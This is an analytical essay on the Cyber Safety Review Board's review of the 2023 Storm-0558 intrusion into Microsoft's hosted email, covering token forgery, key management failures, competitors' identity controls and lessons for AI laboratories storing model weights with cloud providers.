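# The Cyber Safety Review Board's Storm-0558 report as evidence on trusting cloud providers with AI model weights

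## How a stolen Microsoft key opened customers' mailboxes

AI laboratories rent much of the computing they use to train and run their models from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the data centers and operate the machines. Each customer works in a tenant, a separate area of the provider's cloud, and relies on the provider's software to keep everyone else out. A laboratory that works this way stores its model weights on the provider's hardware. The weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement. A documented security failure at a provider can help laboratories judge the risk of storing weights there.

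In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 at the time and has called it Antique Typhoon since August 2024. The group had obtained a secret Microsoft key that let it impersonate users, so it didn't need customers' passwords or malicious software on their computers. In August 2023, the US Secretary of Homeland Security gave the case to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that had already reviewed two other cyber incidents. The Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) calls the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

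The Board spoke to 20 organizations, including victims, investigators and Microsoft's main competitors, and Microsoft cooperated fully. But most of the Board's footnotes about how Microsoft's systems worked internally cite meetings with Microsoft. That part of the account is Microsoft's own, and outsiders could check it mainly against what they had seen from the customer's side.

A trust boundary separates the parties a security design relies on from the parties it must defend against. Customers who store email with a cloud provider normally place the provider on the trusted side, as do laboratories that store model weights with one. Storm-0558 got its access from the provider's side of the boundary. Its requests to the mail service looked like requests from users Microsoft had already authenticated.

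### How a signed token works

When someone opens web mail, the cloud's identity system checks the password, not the mail service. The identity system verifies who a user or program is and issues a token, a signed digital pass that the user's browser sends with its requests.

Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) sets out the mechanism. The identity system holds a private signing key and publishes a matching public key. It signs each token with the private key, and any service that receives the token checks the signature with the public one. If $m$ stands for the contents of the token, $sk$ for the private key and $pk$ for the public key, the identity system computes a signature

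$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$$

and the mail service computes $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which comes out true only if someone who held $sk$ signed exactly those contents. Publishing $pk$ does no harm, since it lets anyone check a token and nobody make one.

This arrangement lets one identity system serve many networks because, as Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains, the system never has to give other services an up-to-date list of genuine tokens. But a signature check alone shows only that somebody with the key signed the token, not that the identity system issued it. A thief with a copy of $sk$ can therefore sign a token with any contents he likes, and it will pass the check. Microsoft calls this token forgery. Because the forger never has to contact the identity system, that system has no record of the token, and changing the victim's password does not help.

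### A key from 2016

Microsoft runs one identity system for consumers and another for organizations. The consumer system, which covers personal accounts such as Hotmail and Outlook.com, is more than 20 years old. The newer enterprise system is called Entra, formerly Azure Active Directory. Each system has its own signing keys, and a service that holds an organization's mail should reject a token signed with a consumer key. Storm-0558 obtained a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

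Providers limit the damage from a stolen key by rotating keys, which means regularly introducing a new key and withdrawing the old one. A stolen copy stops working once its key is withdrawn, even if nobody has noticed the theft. According to the Board, Microsoft had automated rotation in its enterprise system and intended to do the same in its consumer system, but had not done so before the intrusion. Staff rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, a major cloud outage that Microsoft linked to the manual process led it to stop rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automated alert to warn the responsible teams that an active key was getting old.

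Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It told the Board that it delayed the removal because of unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems. Services still accepted the key's signatures in May 2023.

Microsoft has described the stolen key as "inactive", which can mislead. Its identity system had stopped using the key to sign new tokens, but the services that check tokens still accepted those signed with it, so a thief could use the key to forge tokens that worked.

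The key's age explains why it still worked. Its ability to open the mail of government departments, even though it was a consumer key, goes back to a change Microsoft made in September 2018. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), customers wanted to build applications that worked for both personal and organizational accounts, so Microsoft introduced a shared endpoint, a public web address where an application could fetch the current public keys of both identity systems in one list. An application that used this list had to work out for itself which keys were valid for which kind of account.

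Microsoft updated its documentation to explain this but did not update the software libraries, the ready-made code that developers at Microsoft and its partners used to check tokens. The libraries verified a token's signature but did not check which kind of key had signed it. When Microsoft moved its mail systems to the shared endpoint in 2022, the mail developers assumed that the libraries did all the necessary checks, so they added none of their own. From then on, Exchange Online, which hosts organizations' mail, would accept a token for an organization's mailbox even if it was signed with a consumer key.

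If the group already had the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, then by Microsoft's chronology the key could not yet open enterprise mail. That became possible about a year later, when the mail developers made a change for unrelated reasons.

### One forged token, check by check

Suppose the group wants to read a ministry official's mailbox. This example simplifies the format of a real token but keeps the parts that matter. The group writes a token that names Microsoft's enterprise identity system as the issuer, the official as the user, and the ministry's tenant as the one the user belongs to. It sets an expiry time, signs the token with the 2016 consumer key, and attaches a label identifying the public key that the receiving service should use to check the signature. The mail service finds that public key on the shared list and begins the check.

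| Check | What a pass should mean | Result for the forged token |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone who holds the private half of a listed key signed these contents | Passes, because the group holds the private half |
| Issuer | The token names an identity system that the mail service relies on | Passes if the service only reads the name, because the group wrote it |
| Key type | The key belongs to the identity system that the token names | Would fail, but the mail service did not make this check |
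| Tenant | The token names the tenant that owns the mailbox | Passes, because the group wrote in the ministry's tenant |

Whoever writes a token chooses everything in its body, including the names of the issuer and the tenant. A service can therefore trust those names only if the token's signature is valid and the service knows whose key made it. The check that ties the key to the issuer was missing. Microsoft treats the issuer and key-type checks as one step, which it calls issuer/scope validation.

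The same point fits in two lines. Let $K_c$ be the set of consumer keys and $K_e$ the set of enterprise keys. For a token that claims to come from the enterprise identity system, the mail service in effect applied the rule

$$\text{accept if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) \text{ is true for some } pk \in K_c \cup K_e$$

when the rule should have been

$$\text{accept if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) \text{ is true for some } pk \in K_e.$$

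A service that downloads only the enterprise keys rejects tokens signed with consumer keys without any extra code, because no consumer key is on its list. Merging the lists removed that protection, so developers had to write code to check which type of key had signed a token.

Another flaw let the group renew its access after it had signed in with a forged token. According to Microsoft, the group asked Outlook Web Access (the browser version of the mail service) for an access token to Exchange Online. One of the service's programming interfaces would issue a new token to anyone who presented an earlier one from the same interface. The group's scripts then downloaded messages, attachments and whole conversations, and could send their requests through the anonymity network Tor or through proxy servers. Some of the group's servers were located near the targets. The Board thought this was probably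 an attempt to blend in with ordinary traffic.

It is still unclear how the group learned that a consumer key would work on enterprise mail. Microsoft speculated to the Board that the group found out by trial and error, and believed it had been researching Microsoft's technology in test tenants. The key and the flaw together let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, and the Board thought the key could also have opened some applications other than email.

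### From the first access to the last fix

The State Department noticed odd activity in its mail systems on June 15, 2023, through detailed logs it paid extra for, and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft's investigators first pursued the most likely explanation, that the group had infected the customer's devices or stolen its credentials. According to Lawfare, they investigated for ten days before they understood that the group was making its own tokens.

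The wrong assumption wasted other investigators' time too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice that the group was probably stealing tokens from users' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, although the devices had nothing to do with the intrusion.

Microsoft's analysts saw that the mail service's internal records of the group's sessions did not match any token that the enterprise identity system had logged. This suggested that the tokens were forged, and the analysts first suspected a stolen enterprise key. On closer analysis, they found that the signatures came from the old consumer key. This made the investigation much easier, because no Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key. Any such signature in the logs marked the group's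 activity, so Microsoft used these signatures to trace which accounts the group had entered.

The Board dates this discovery to June 26. It dates the invalidation of the stolen key to June 24, two days earlier, and does not explain the order. For the June 24 date it cites Microsoft's analysis of July 2023, but that page, as it now stands, has a different sequence:

- On June 26 Microsoft stopped the token renewals that the group had been abusing.
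- On June 27 it blocked tokens signed with the stolen key from web mail, which ended the group's access to enterprise mail.
- On June 29 it finished replacing the key and revoked all consumer signing keys that had been valid at the time.
- On July 3 it blocked use of the key for the affected consumer customers, so that tokens already in circulation would fail.

Microsoft's sequence makes more sense, because the company had no obvious reason to revoke the key on June 24 if it first recognized a forged signature on June 26. The difference of a few days changes little about the harm, but it means the public record doesn't firmly establish when the stolen key stopped working.

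Either way, the group kept reading mail after the first call to Microsoft on June 16. The State Department told the FBI that the group had been in its mailboxes between June 13 and June 20.

After the key stopped working, the group tried and failed to make new tokens with it, then almost immediately switched to phishing. Microsoft takes this switch as a sign that the group had no other usable signing key. The inference is reasonable, though a group with a second key might well hold it in reserve after losing the first.

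Microsoft (2023) told customers in its first notice on the intrusion that it had also strengthened the libraries that check tokens, and it encouraged customers who used them to install the update at their next maintenance window. Microsoft could repair its own mail service, but outside developers who had built on the same libraries had to install the new versions themselves.

### What the group took

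The Board counted 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of which were in the United States. Microsoft had first put the number of organizations at about 25. The victims outside the United States included four government bodies, three private companies and four educational institutions. The 22 organizations also included three think tanks. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. There is no comparable figure for the other victims, and for several British organizations the Board recorded only that the number was unknown.

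The choice of mailboxes suggests a narrow purpose. The group read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing; Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia; and Don Bacon, a congressman active on Taiwan. State Department analysts saw that the first compromised accounts belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. By June 19 they had found six such accounts, and seven more were found later. Going by the Board's count, the 60,000 emails came from these thirteen accounts.

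Microsoft believes the group limited itself, weighing what it wanted to learn against the risk of discovery. The Board added that the group probably put urgent and valuable targets first. The technique could have opened almost any customer's mailbox, so if they are right, the figure of 22 organizations reflects the group's interests that summer.

Microsoft published May 15 as the starting date, six weeks before June 26, but the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. Microsoft based that date on logs that it kept, as standard practice, for 30 days. When its investigation opened on June 16, those logs went back only to about the middle of May. Microsoft's list of the proxy servers that the group used during the campaign begins on March 9, which is consistent with an earlier start but doesn't prove one. Dates for individual victims also changed. Microsoft first told the Commerce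 Department that the group had entered its systems on June 21, but later logs put the first access on June 6.

### A group with a long interest in login systems

Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000. Microsoft judges with moderate confidence that the group is based in China and that its aim is espionage. Microsoft bases this partly on the group's working hours, eight to five China time, Monday to Friday. The group usually targets diplomatic and legislative bodies in the United States and Europe, people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs, think tanks, and makers of telecommunications equipment. It usually phishes and steals individual users' credentials. Microsoft had not seen it forge tokens with a provider's key before this intrusion.

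Other companies may have faced a similar attack. After the intrusion became public, Google's Threat Analysis Group linked Storm-0558 to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA. At RSA, the intruders stole the secret keys behind SecurID, a small device that generated login codes for tens of millions of people. In Operation Aurora, they stole intellectual property from Google and got into selected Gmail accounts. Google told the Board that they had also been looking for the location of the source code for account login, the names of the engineers who worked on it, and the place where Google managed the keys for its login cookies (the small files that keep a user signed in).

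In its report's summary, the Board wrote that industry connects Storm-0558 with both operations. In the body, it wrote more carefully that Google connects "at least one entity tied to this threat actor" with the earlier group. Shared personnel or infrastructure could explain that connection as well as a single continuous organization could.

At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, cited the earlier Aurora and RSA cases to argue that every technology provider had been on notice for more than a decade. His remarks are in *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), the committee's official record of the hearing. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, went further, saying the intrusion was unsophisticated by any measure and exploited basic, well-known weaknesses. But the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure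 Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, had told the Board that the campaign was consistent with a highly sophisticated nation-state actor, especially in its knowledge of identity systems.

Green is right about the weaknesses, at least about the old key that nobody had withdrawn, but he is less convincing about the attackers. They had to obtain a signing key, discover that it worked where it should not, and build the tools to use it at scale. Nobody outside the group can yet describe how they obtained the key.

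### How the group got the key

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography to an insider who copied the key when it was created. It assigned people to each hypothesis to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it today. Nine months later the work was still going on, and the Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

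In September 2023 Microsoft published an account that for a time appeared to explain how the key was stolen. It began with a crash of the consumer signing system in April 2021. When a program crashes, the computer can save a snapshot of the program's memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to study. Crash dumps should leave out sensitive material, but according to Microsoft a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of events) had let the key into this one. Staff who believed the dump was harmless had moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Storm-0558 could have reached it there through an engineer's account it had compromised. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept any from that time, but it called this route the most probable one.

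*Storm-0558 Update*, by the cloud security company Wiz, praised Microsoft's openness but said the new account raised as many questions as it answered. In March 2024, six months after publishing the account, Microsoft corrected it. Microsoft said that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and that the race condition affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft had originally described moving dumps out of that environment as standard procedure, but now wrote only that it had not been forbidden at the time.

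Microsoft's "leading hypothesis" remained that operational errors had let key material out of the secure environment, and that the group had then reached it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineering account. This is the September account without the crash dump, which had been its only specific detail. The Board understood Microsoft to consider the crash-dump theory no more probable than the others. Both statements can be true, since a key can escape through operational error in many ways, but a hypothesis that broad is hard to test or rule out.

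The compromised account is the best-documented part of the intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G and advanced networking company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already broken into an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase because of the engineer's expertise in those fields. After the purchase Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the compromised device connected to Microsoft's network. The group captured one of the engineer's authentication tokens and replayed it to pass as a Microsoft employee. It had access between April and August 2021 and opened various documents on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Microsoft judged that the group was looking specifically for material on identity and on the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

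No direct evidence links this compromise to the stolen key. Microsoft considers a connection likely because it knows of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network. That argument depends on Microsoft's ability to notice intrusions, and Microsoft did not notice the theft of the key. The circumstantial evidence is somewhat stronger. The group was inside the corporate network in the right period, was looking for the right kind of information and, according to Microsoft, had been interested in stealing and replaying tokens since at least August 2021. Microsoft widened its investigation to search for the key across its network, but by the time the Board finished its review, it had not reported finding any trace of the key on a system that the engineer's account could reach. It also found no evidence of a malicious insider or of a break-in at the signing system itself.

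No public account since March 2024 has established how the actor obtained the key. At the hearing that June, Thompson said that "we still do not know how the threat actor accessed that signing key," MeriTalk reported. In September 2024, when Microsoft published the first progress report on its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* described the investigation into the theft as ongoing. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) said the company's improvements helped to mitigate the attack vectors "that we suspect the actor used".

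The Board considered the loss of a key far more serious for customers when nobody knows how it was lost. A provider that knows how a key was stolen can close that route and show that it has done so. Microsoft does not know, so it has closed the routes it thinks plausible. It further isolated the consumer signing systems from its corporate network and moved their keys to the store it uses for enterprise keys. These measures may well have closed the route the group used. The Board also found no evidence to settle whether the group took other keys or sensitive data along with the 2016 key.

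## The Board's view that Microsoft failed where other providers did not

The Board could judge Microsoft without knowing how Storm-0558 got the key, because a provider can prepare for a key's theft by making keys expire quickly and by checking tokens against records that a thief cannot alter. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the other major providers had worked on this danger since Operation Aurora in 2009, and Microsoft had not given it enough priority. In its strongest form, the argument is that competitors were already defending against a long-known threat, so Microsoft can't claim the problem was too new or too hard.

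### The seven grounds

The Board gave seven grounds for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It did not notice the loss of its signing key, and learned of the intrusion from a customer.
3. Other providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 it let a laptop from a newly acquired company connect to its corporate network without detecting that hackers had compromised it.
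5. It left inaccurate public statements about the theft of the key uncorrected for months.
6. In January 2024 it disclosed that a different state-backed group, Midnight Blizzard, had broken into its corporate email.
7. So much of national security, the economy and public health depends on its products that it has to meet the highest standards.

Of these grounds, the avoidable errors and the comparison with other providers give the Board's view the most support. Microsoft's importance is a reason to expect more of the company, but it isn't evidence that the company did badly. The Midnight Blizzard intrusion fell outside the Board's assignment, so the Board had to rely on what others had published about it.

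The laptop belonged to the Affirmed Networks engineer whose account the group used in 2021. Microsoft told the Board that it checks acquired companies for signs of compromise "where applicable", depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, and that it may fix problems before or after the purchase closes. In Recommendation 9, the Board advised all large companies to check acquisitions more thoroughly, because small companies may have weaker security and attackers may target them once a purchase is announced. Microsoft announced the Affirmed purchase only four weeks before completing it.

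The Board's argument is weakest where it infers a poor security "culture" from individual errors. The Board conceded that any one of the failings might be understandable but said that together they showed a failure of governance. Its best example is Microsoft's decision in 2021, after an outage, to stop rotating consumer keys without making an automated replacement a priority. Microsoft protected the availability of its service and accepted a growing security risk. The Board contrasted this with a 2002 email in which Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief software architect and chairman, told all staff to choose security whenever it competed with new features. But the Board gave no figures on security staff or budgets, and it did not compare Microsoft's internal decisions with those of its competitors.

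In its first two recommendations, the Board asked Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan for security reform with specific deadlines, hold managers to it, and consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had substantially improved. In Recommendation 3, it asked every provider to take responsibility for its customers' security and make it a priority for senior leaders.

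### What would have stopped the intrusion

The Board backed the word "preventable" with a chain of counterfactuals:

- If Microsoft had kept rotating consumer keys by hand, or had finished automating the rotation, or had set up alerts for aging keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023.
- If it had avoided or caught the error that let consumer keys open enterprise mail, the group could not have reached the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer.
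- If it had looked for tokens that did not match the way its own systems build them, it could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion without a customer's help.
- If it had run the other identity controls that competitors had, it could have blocked or detected this line of attack.

The counterfactual about enterprise mail is the firmest, because it holds however the group obtained the consumer key.

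Key rotation is less certain to have stopped the intrusion. The Board is right that the 2016 key would have expired, but a group that could return to the signing system might have stolen a newer one. Nobody can rule that out while the route of the theft is unknown. If the group took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, regular rotation would have made the stolen copy useless before the mail system began accepting consumer keys in 2022.

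An alert about the key's age would probably have helped the least. Microsoft had already postponed this key's retirement, so at least some of its staff knew it was overdue.

### Six months without a correction

Microsoft's handling of its public explanation also gave the Board evidence about whether customers could rely on what the company told them. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published its crash-dump account and wrote that its technical investigation had concluded. It later told the Board that it had realized soon after publication that the account was inaccurate. The investigation was still going on.

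Microsoft admitted the error to the Board in November 2023 and said it was considering a new or updated post but had not decided. When the Board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information, and that it would keep assessing the post "upon completion of the investigation." Early in the review, it had also told the Board that it believed the errors were "not material."

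The Board kept asking about the post, and on March 5, 2024, Microsoft answered that it would update it in the "near future." Microsoft added a correction to the original page on March 12. The Board's report is dated March 20.

Microsoft had some basis for its view. It told the Board in November that the number of customers affected, the depth of the intrusion and its timing had not changed. A customer asking whether the group had read its mail would have got the same answer before and after the correction.

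But customers also had to decide what to do next, and the error mattered a great deal to that decision. Someone who read the September post would have thought that Microsoft had found the hole and closed it. A customer who knew that the cause was still unknown might reasonably have moved sensitive files or paid for more monitoring. The Board rejected the description "not material" because customers lacked facts they needed for their own risk assessments.

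The delay is also harder to excuse than the original mistake. Investigators often publish theories that later fail, but Microsoft knew for at least four months that it had no evidence for its theory and did not correct the post, even while a government board was asking about it.

### What the competitors did differently

The Board described identity controls at three other companies. Each deals with a stolen key in a different way.

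Google rebuilt its identity system to rely as much as possible on stateful tokens. When the system issues one, it gives the token a unique identifier and records it in a database. A service that receives the token checks the record as well as the signature. If $D$ is the set of tokens that the identity system has recorded, and the other symbols mean what they did before, the rule becomes

$$\text{accept if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) \text{ is true and } m \in D.$$

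A thief with the signing key can produce a valid signature on any contents $m$, but he cannot add $m$ to the record $D$ unless he also breaks into the system that keeps it. Storm-0558's tokens would therefore have failed the check against $D$ at the first request. Microsoft's analysts made much the same check by hand, but only after the tokens had been used.

The drawback is that every check now depends on an up-to-date record, which ordinary signed tokens were meant to avoid. The Board also noted that a provider can't use this method for outside companies' services that rely on its identity system. Google shortened the lifetime of tokens it does not record and fully automated key rotation where it could. The Board suggested monthly rotation as an example, which would leave a thief with weeks to use a stolen key, whereas the key that Storm-0558 used was about seven years old.

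Amazon avoids bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, as cash does. Under its protocol, called Signature Version 4, each user or program has its own secret $k$. The secret never signs anything directly. The user's software derives a narrower key from it and uses that key to sign one particular request:

$$k' = \mathrm{Derive}(k, \text{scope}), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k', \text{request}).$$

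Someone who intercepts a signed request to read one file can repeat that request but cannot change it to request another file. Each user has a separate secret, so a thief who steals one can act only as that user. The design removes the single key that opens everything, but customers still have to trust Amazon, because it runs a system that can check all these signatures and a deep enough break-in there could do wide damage.

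Oracle's cloud requires each tenant to sign its requests with its own key pair, so a stolen private key would give access to only one tenant. Storm-0558 would have needed 22 keys to read mail at 22 organizations.

Amazon's and Oracle's methods suit software that sends requests to a cloud service. A person who opens web mail in a browser, however, usually signs in once and then needs lasting proof of that sign-in. The Board did not describe how Amazon or Oracle protect browser sessions, so the comparison with Microsoft's mail service is inexact.

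Recommendation 6 collected these methods and several others into a list of practices for all providers. The remaining ones would mostly have made the key harder to steal or the forgery easier to notice:

| Practice | How it works | Likely effect on the 2023 intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated key storage | Keys sit in separate systems, where possible in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key internally and is built never to release it | Might have prevented the theft, depending on how it happened |
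| Common checking code | All of a provider's services use the same software library to check tokens | Would have made the repair faster, but would have prevented the flaw only if the library checked the type of key |
| Hidden marks in tokens | Genuine tokens contain data that outsiders do not know to include | Could have raised an alarm at the first forged token, unless the group had copied the marks |
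| Linked tokens | Logs show which tokens came from the same sign-in | Would have helped victims trace what the group did after it got in |

The Board wrote that every practice on its list would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. That is doubtful for bound tokens, which work only within one session or for one request. Binding stops a thief from reusing someone else's token, but Storm-0558 made its own tokens and could probably have bound them to its own sessions. The Board pointed mainly to the time investigators lost looking for reused tokens. Binding might have helped more in 2021, against the replay of the Affirmed engineer's token.

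### Choosing a provider by its controls

For an AI laboratory, the Board's reasoning leads to a practical conclusion: providers differ in ways that affect the damage from a stolen key, so a laboratory should ask about those differences before it stores weights with one of them. The Board did not write about laboratories, but its recommendations translate easily into questions:

- Which keys can authorize access to our tenant, and can any of them authorize access to other customers' tenants too?
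- How often does each of those keys rotate, and who gets a warning when a rotation fails?
- Do your storage services check that you issued a token, or only that its signature is valid?
- How long do you keep records of access to the keys themselves?

On the last of these, Recommendation 5 sets a standard. The Board wanted providers to log all access to signing keys, to keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires, and to keep some kinds for ten years or more. (Recommendation 4 asked providers to stop charging customers extra for security logs.)

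Such an audit would have only partly caught Microsoft's problem in, say, late 2022. A customer who asked about the keys for its enterprise tenant would have been truthfully reassured that Microsoft rotated them automatically. But the danger came from a key in a separate, older system that nobody thought could open enterprise mail. Microsoft could not have disclosed the flaw because it did not know about it. An auditor would have needed to ask about the consumer keys too, and then test whether the mail service rejected them.

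Few customers can do that on their own, and they could not rely on official approval instead. The Board found that the security rules for government systems did not consistently require sound management of keys or tokens. In Recommendation 8, it therefore asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to add the lessons of this intrusion to the catalog of security controls it publishes for the US government.

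Recommendation 7 would have helped customers most directly. The Board asked CISA to check every year which recommended practices each major provider to the US government was using, and to publish the results, including any company's refusal to answer. A laboratory could then have compared providers without negotiating access to each one.

### How much the comparison can support

The Board studied Microsoft after a breach, with access to victims, investigators and extensive submissions from the company. It learned about the other providers mainly by asking them, and its footnotes cite only meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle as sources on those companies' controls. Taking part was voluntary, and each of the three was describing its own security during a review of a competitor's failure. Their descriptions may still be accurate, but the Board reported no test of them similar to its check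 of Microsoft's account against a real intrusion.

The Board also wrote that every practice it recommended was in use at one or more major providers. This shows that the practices are feasible at large scale, which is enough to support the claim that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It does not show that any single provider used most of them. A company could rotate its keys very well but store them poorly, and the Board did not publish a provider-by-provider comparison that would reveal this.

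The comparison also has a selection problem, because the Board examined the company whose breach had come to light. The State Department detected that breach because it had paid for extra logs and written its own alerts. A similar theft at another provider might have gone unnoticed. Google's better controls came after hackers had broken into its network in 2009, so a review of Google that year might have read much like the 2024 review of Microsoft.

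The Board's membership raises a smaller concern. Of the twelve members who took part, eight represented federal departments and agencies. The other four came from a policy organization, a bank, Verizon's threat research group and the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. None had a listed affiliation with Amazon, Google or Oracle. The Board named only the members who took part and did not mention recusals, so readers can't tell from its list whether anyone stepped aside because of a conflict of interest. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency each had an official on the Board and also briefed it. All three had helped respond to the intrusion, which gave them useful knowledge and some interest in how the Board described the response.

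For a laboratory, the largest gap in the Board's comparison is its scope, which was limited to how providers verify who is making a request. The Board's list of practices would do little about an administrator whose genuine account has too much access, and nothing about a technician who can physically reach a server. Recommendation 5 does ask providers to watch for insiders' unauthorized use of keys, but a provider could follow the whole list and still have weak controls over its staff and buildings.

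### Oracle's breach in 2025

A year after the Board cited Oracle's request signing as a good example, Oracle had to explain a breach of its own login systems. In March 2025, someone using the name "rose87168" offered six million stolen records for sale and claimed to have taken them from Oracle Cloud's login servers, Channel Insider reported. Oracle told the press, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud," and said that none of its cloud customers had lost any data.

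Oracle soon gave customers a different account in private. *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen* (Singh, 2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Oracle staff had acknowledged an intrusion into a "legacy environment". Oracle told clients that nobody had used the system for eight years and that the stolen credentials therefore posed little risk. But the stolen data reportedly included customers' login credentials from as recently as 2024. Techzine's *Oracle confirms data breach via outdated servers, denies breach of cloud* adds that several customers confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that samples of the data were genuine. It also reports that the seller later posted records from 2025.

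Oracle then wrote to customers that a hacker had published user names from "two obsolete servers" outside Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud platform. It said the passwords on the servers were encrypted or scrambled, so the hacker could not use them to reach any customer's environment or data. TechRadar's *Oracle says "obsolete servers" hacked, denies cloud breach* quotes the letter.

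Oracle's denial of a breach depended on a product name. As Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* explains, the servers belonged to Oracle Cloud Classic, an older service, so the claim that "Oracle Cloud" had not been breached was technically true. Tech Monitor reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called this wordplay because Oracle manages the older service too.

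Outsiders know less about how the intruder got in. SecurityWeek reported that the security company CybelAngel, citing an unnamed source, claimed the attacker had entered Oracle's shared identity service through a Java flaw from 2020 and had been there as early as January 2025. According to Techzine's account of the same claim, the intrusion was discovered only at the end of February.

The control the Board described, per-tenant keys, may work on Oracle's current platform just as Oracle told the Board, and nobody has produced evidence that the intruder defeated it. But the episode makes it less safe to infer from one good control that a company is well run. At both Microsoft and Oracle, the trouble involved an older identity system alongside a newer, better-protected one. Oracle's public denial also resembles the conduct the Board criticized at Microsoft. A customer who read only that denial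 would have had no reason to replace credentials that, according to Bloomberg, were among the stolen data.

A laboratory that chooses a provider based on its controls should ask about every identity system the provider still runs, including any it no longer advertises.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft did not contest the Board's findings. Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security on June 13, 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report "without equivocation or hesitation", according to The Star's *Microsoft faces heat from US Congress over cybersecurity* (2024). GeekWire noted that his prepared testimony put this acceptance first. *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024) also describes plans to make security part of performance reviews across the company, which is close to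 the accountability the Board asked for in its first recommendation.

The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) describes Smith as accepting responsibility at some points in the hearing and deflecting criticism at others. He urged the government to impose consequences on states that hack American systems, which is a fair request but doesn't affect whether Microsoft should have withdrawn a key from 2016.

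His acceptance strengthens the Board's account of Microsoft's own errors, since the company had strong reason to correct any mistakes in it. It can't confirm what the Board wrote about Google, Amazon and Oracle, because Microsoft had no special knowledge of their internal systems. One would also expect Microsoft to accept the report because the government that wrote it is one of its customers.

At least one Board member thought Microsoft had begun to improve by the time the report came out. Rob Joyce, who had represented the National Security Agency, wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to replace outdated technology and strengthen basic security. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, still endorsed the finding that the intrusion was preventable.

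### The end of the Board's work

The Board lost its members before it could follow up. On January 20, 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including the Board. He wrote in his memo of eliminating the misuse of resources, and Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* describes the move as part of a wider cost-cutting effort. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. According to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, the dismissed members could apply to return, but it was unclear what form the committees would take.

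The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had worked with two of the department's other committees, thought the dismissals were politically motivated. Within days of them, he predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. The Board's report on Microsoft shows why independence matters, because in it the Board criticized one of the government's most important suppliers and found fault with the government's own security rules.

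Members of Congress have since proposed replacements for the Board. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. Unlike the Board, which depended on companies' cooperation, the new body could compel witnesses to appear. But it would mainly investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, so a theft by human hackers, like Storm-0558's, might fall outside its scope unless it counted as a weakness in the AI supply chain, which the new body would also study.

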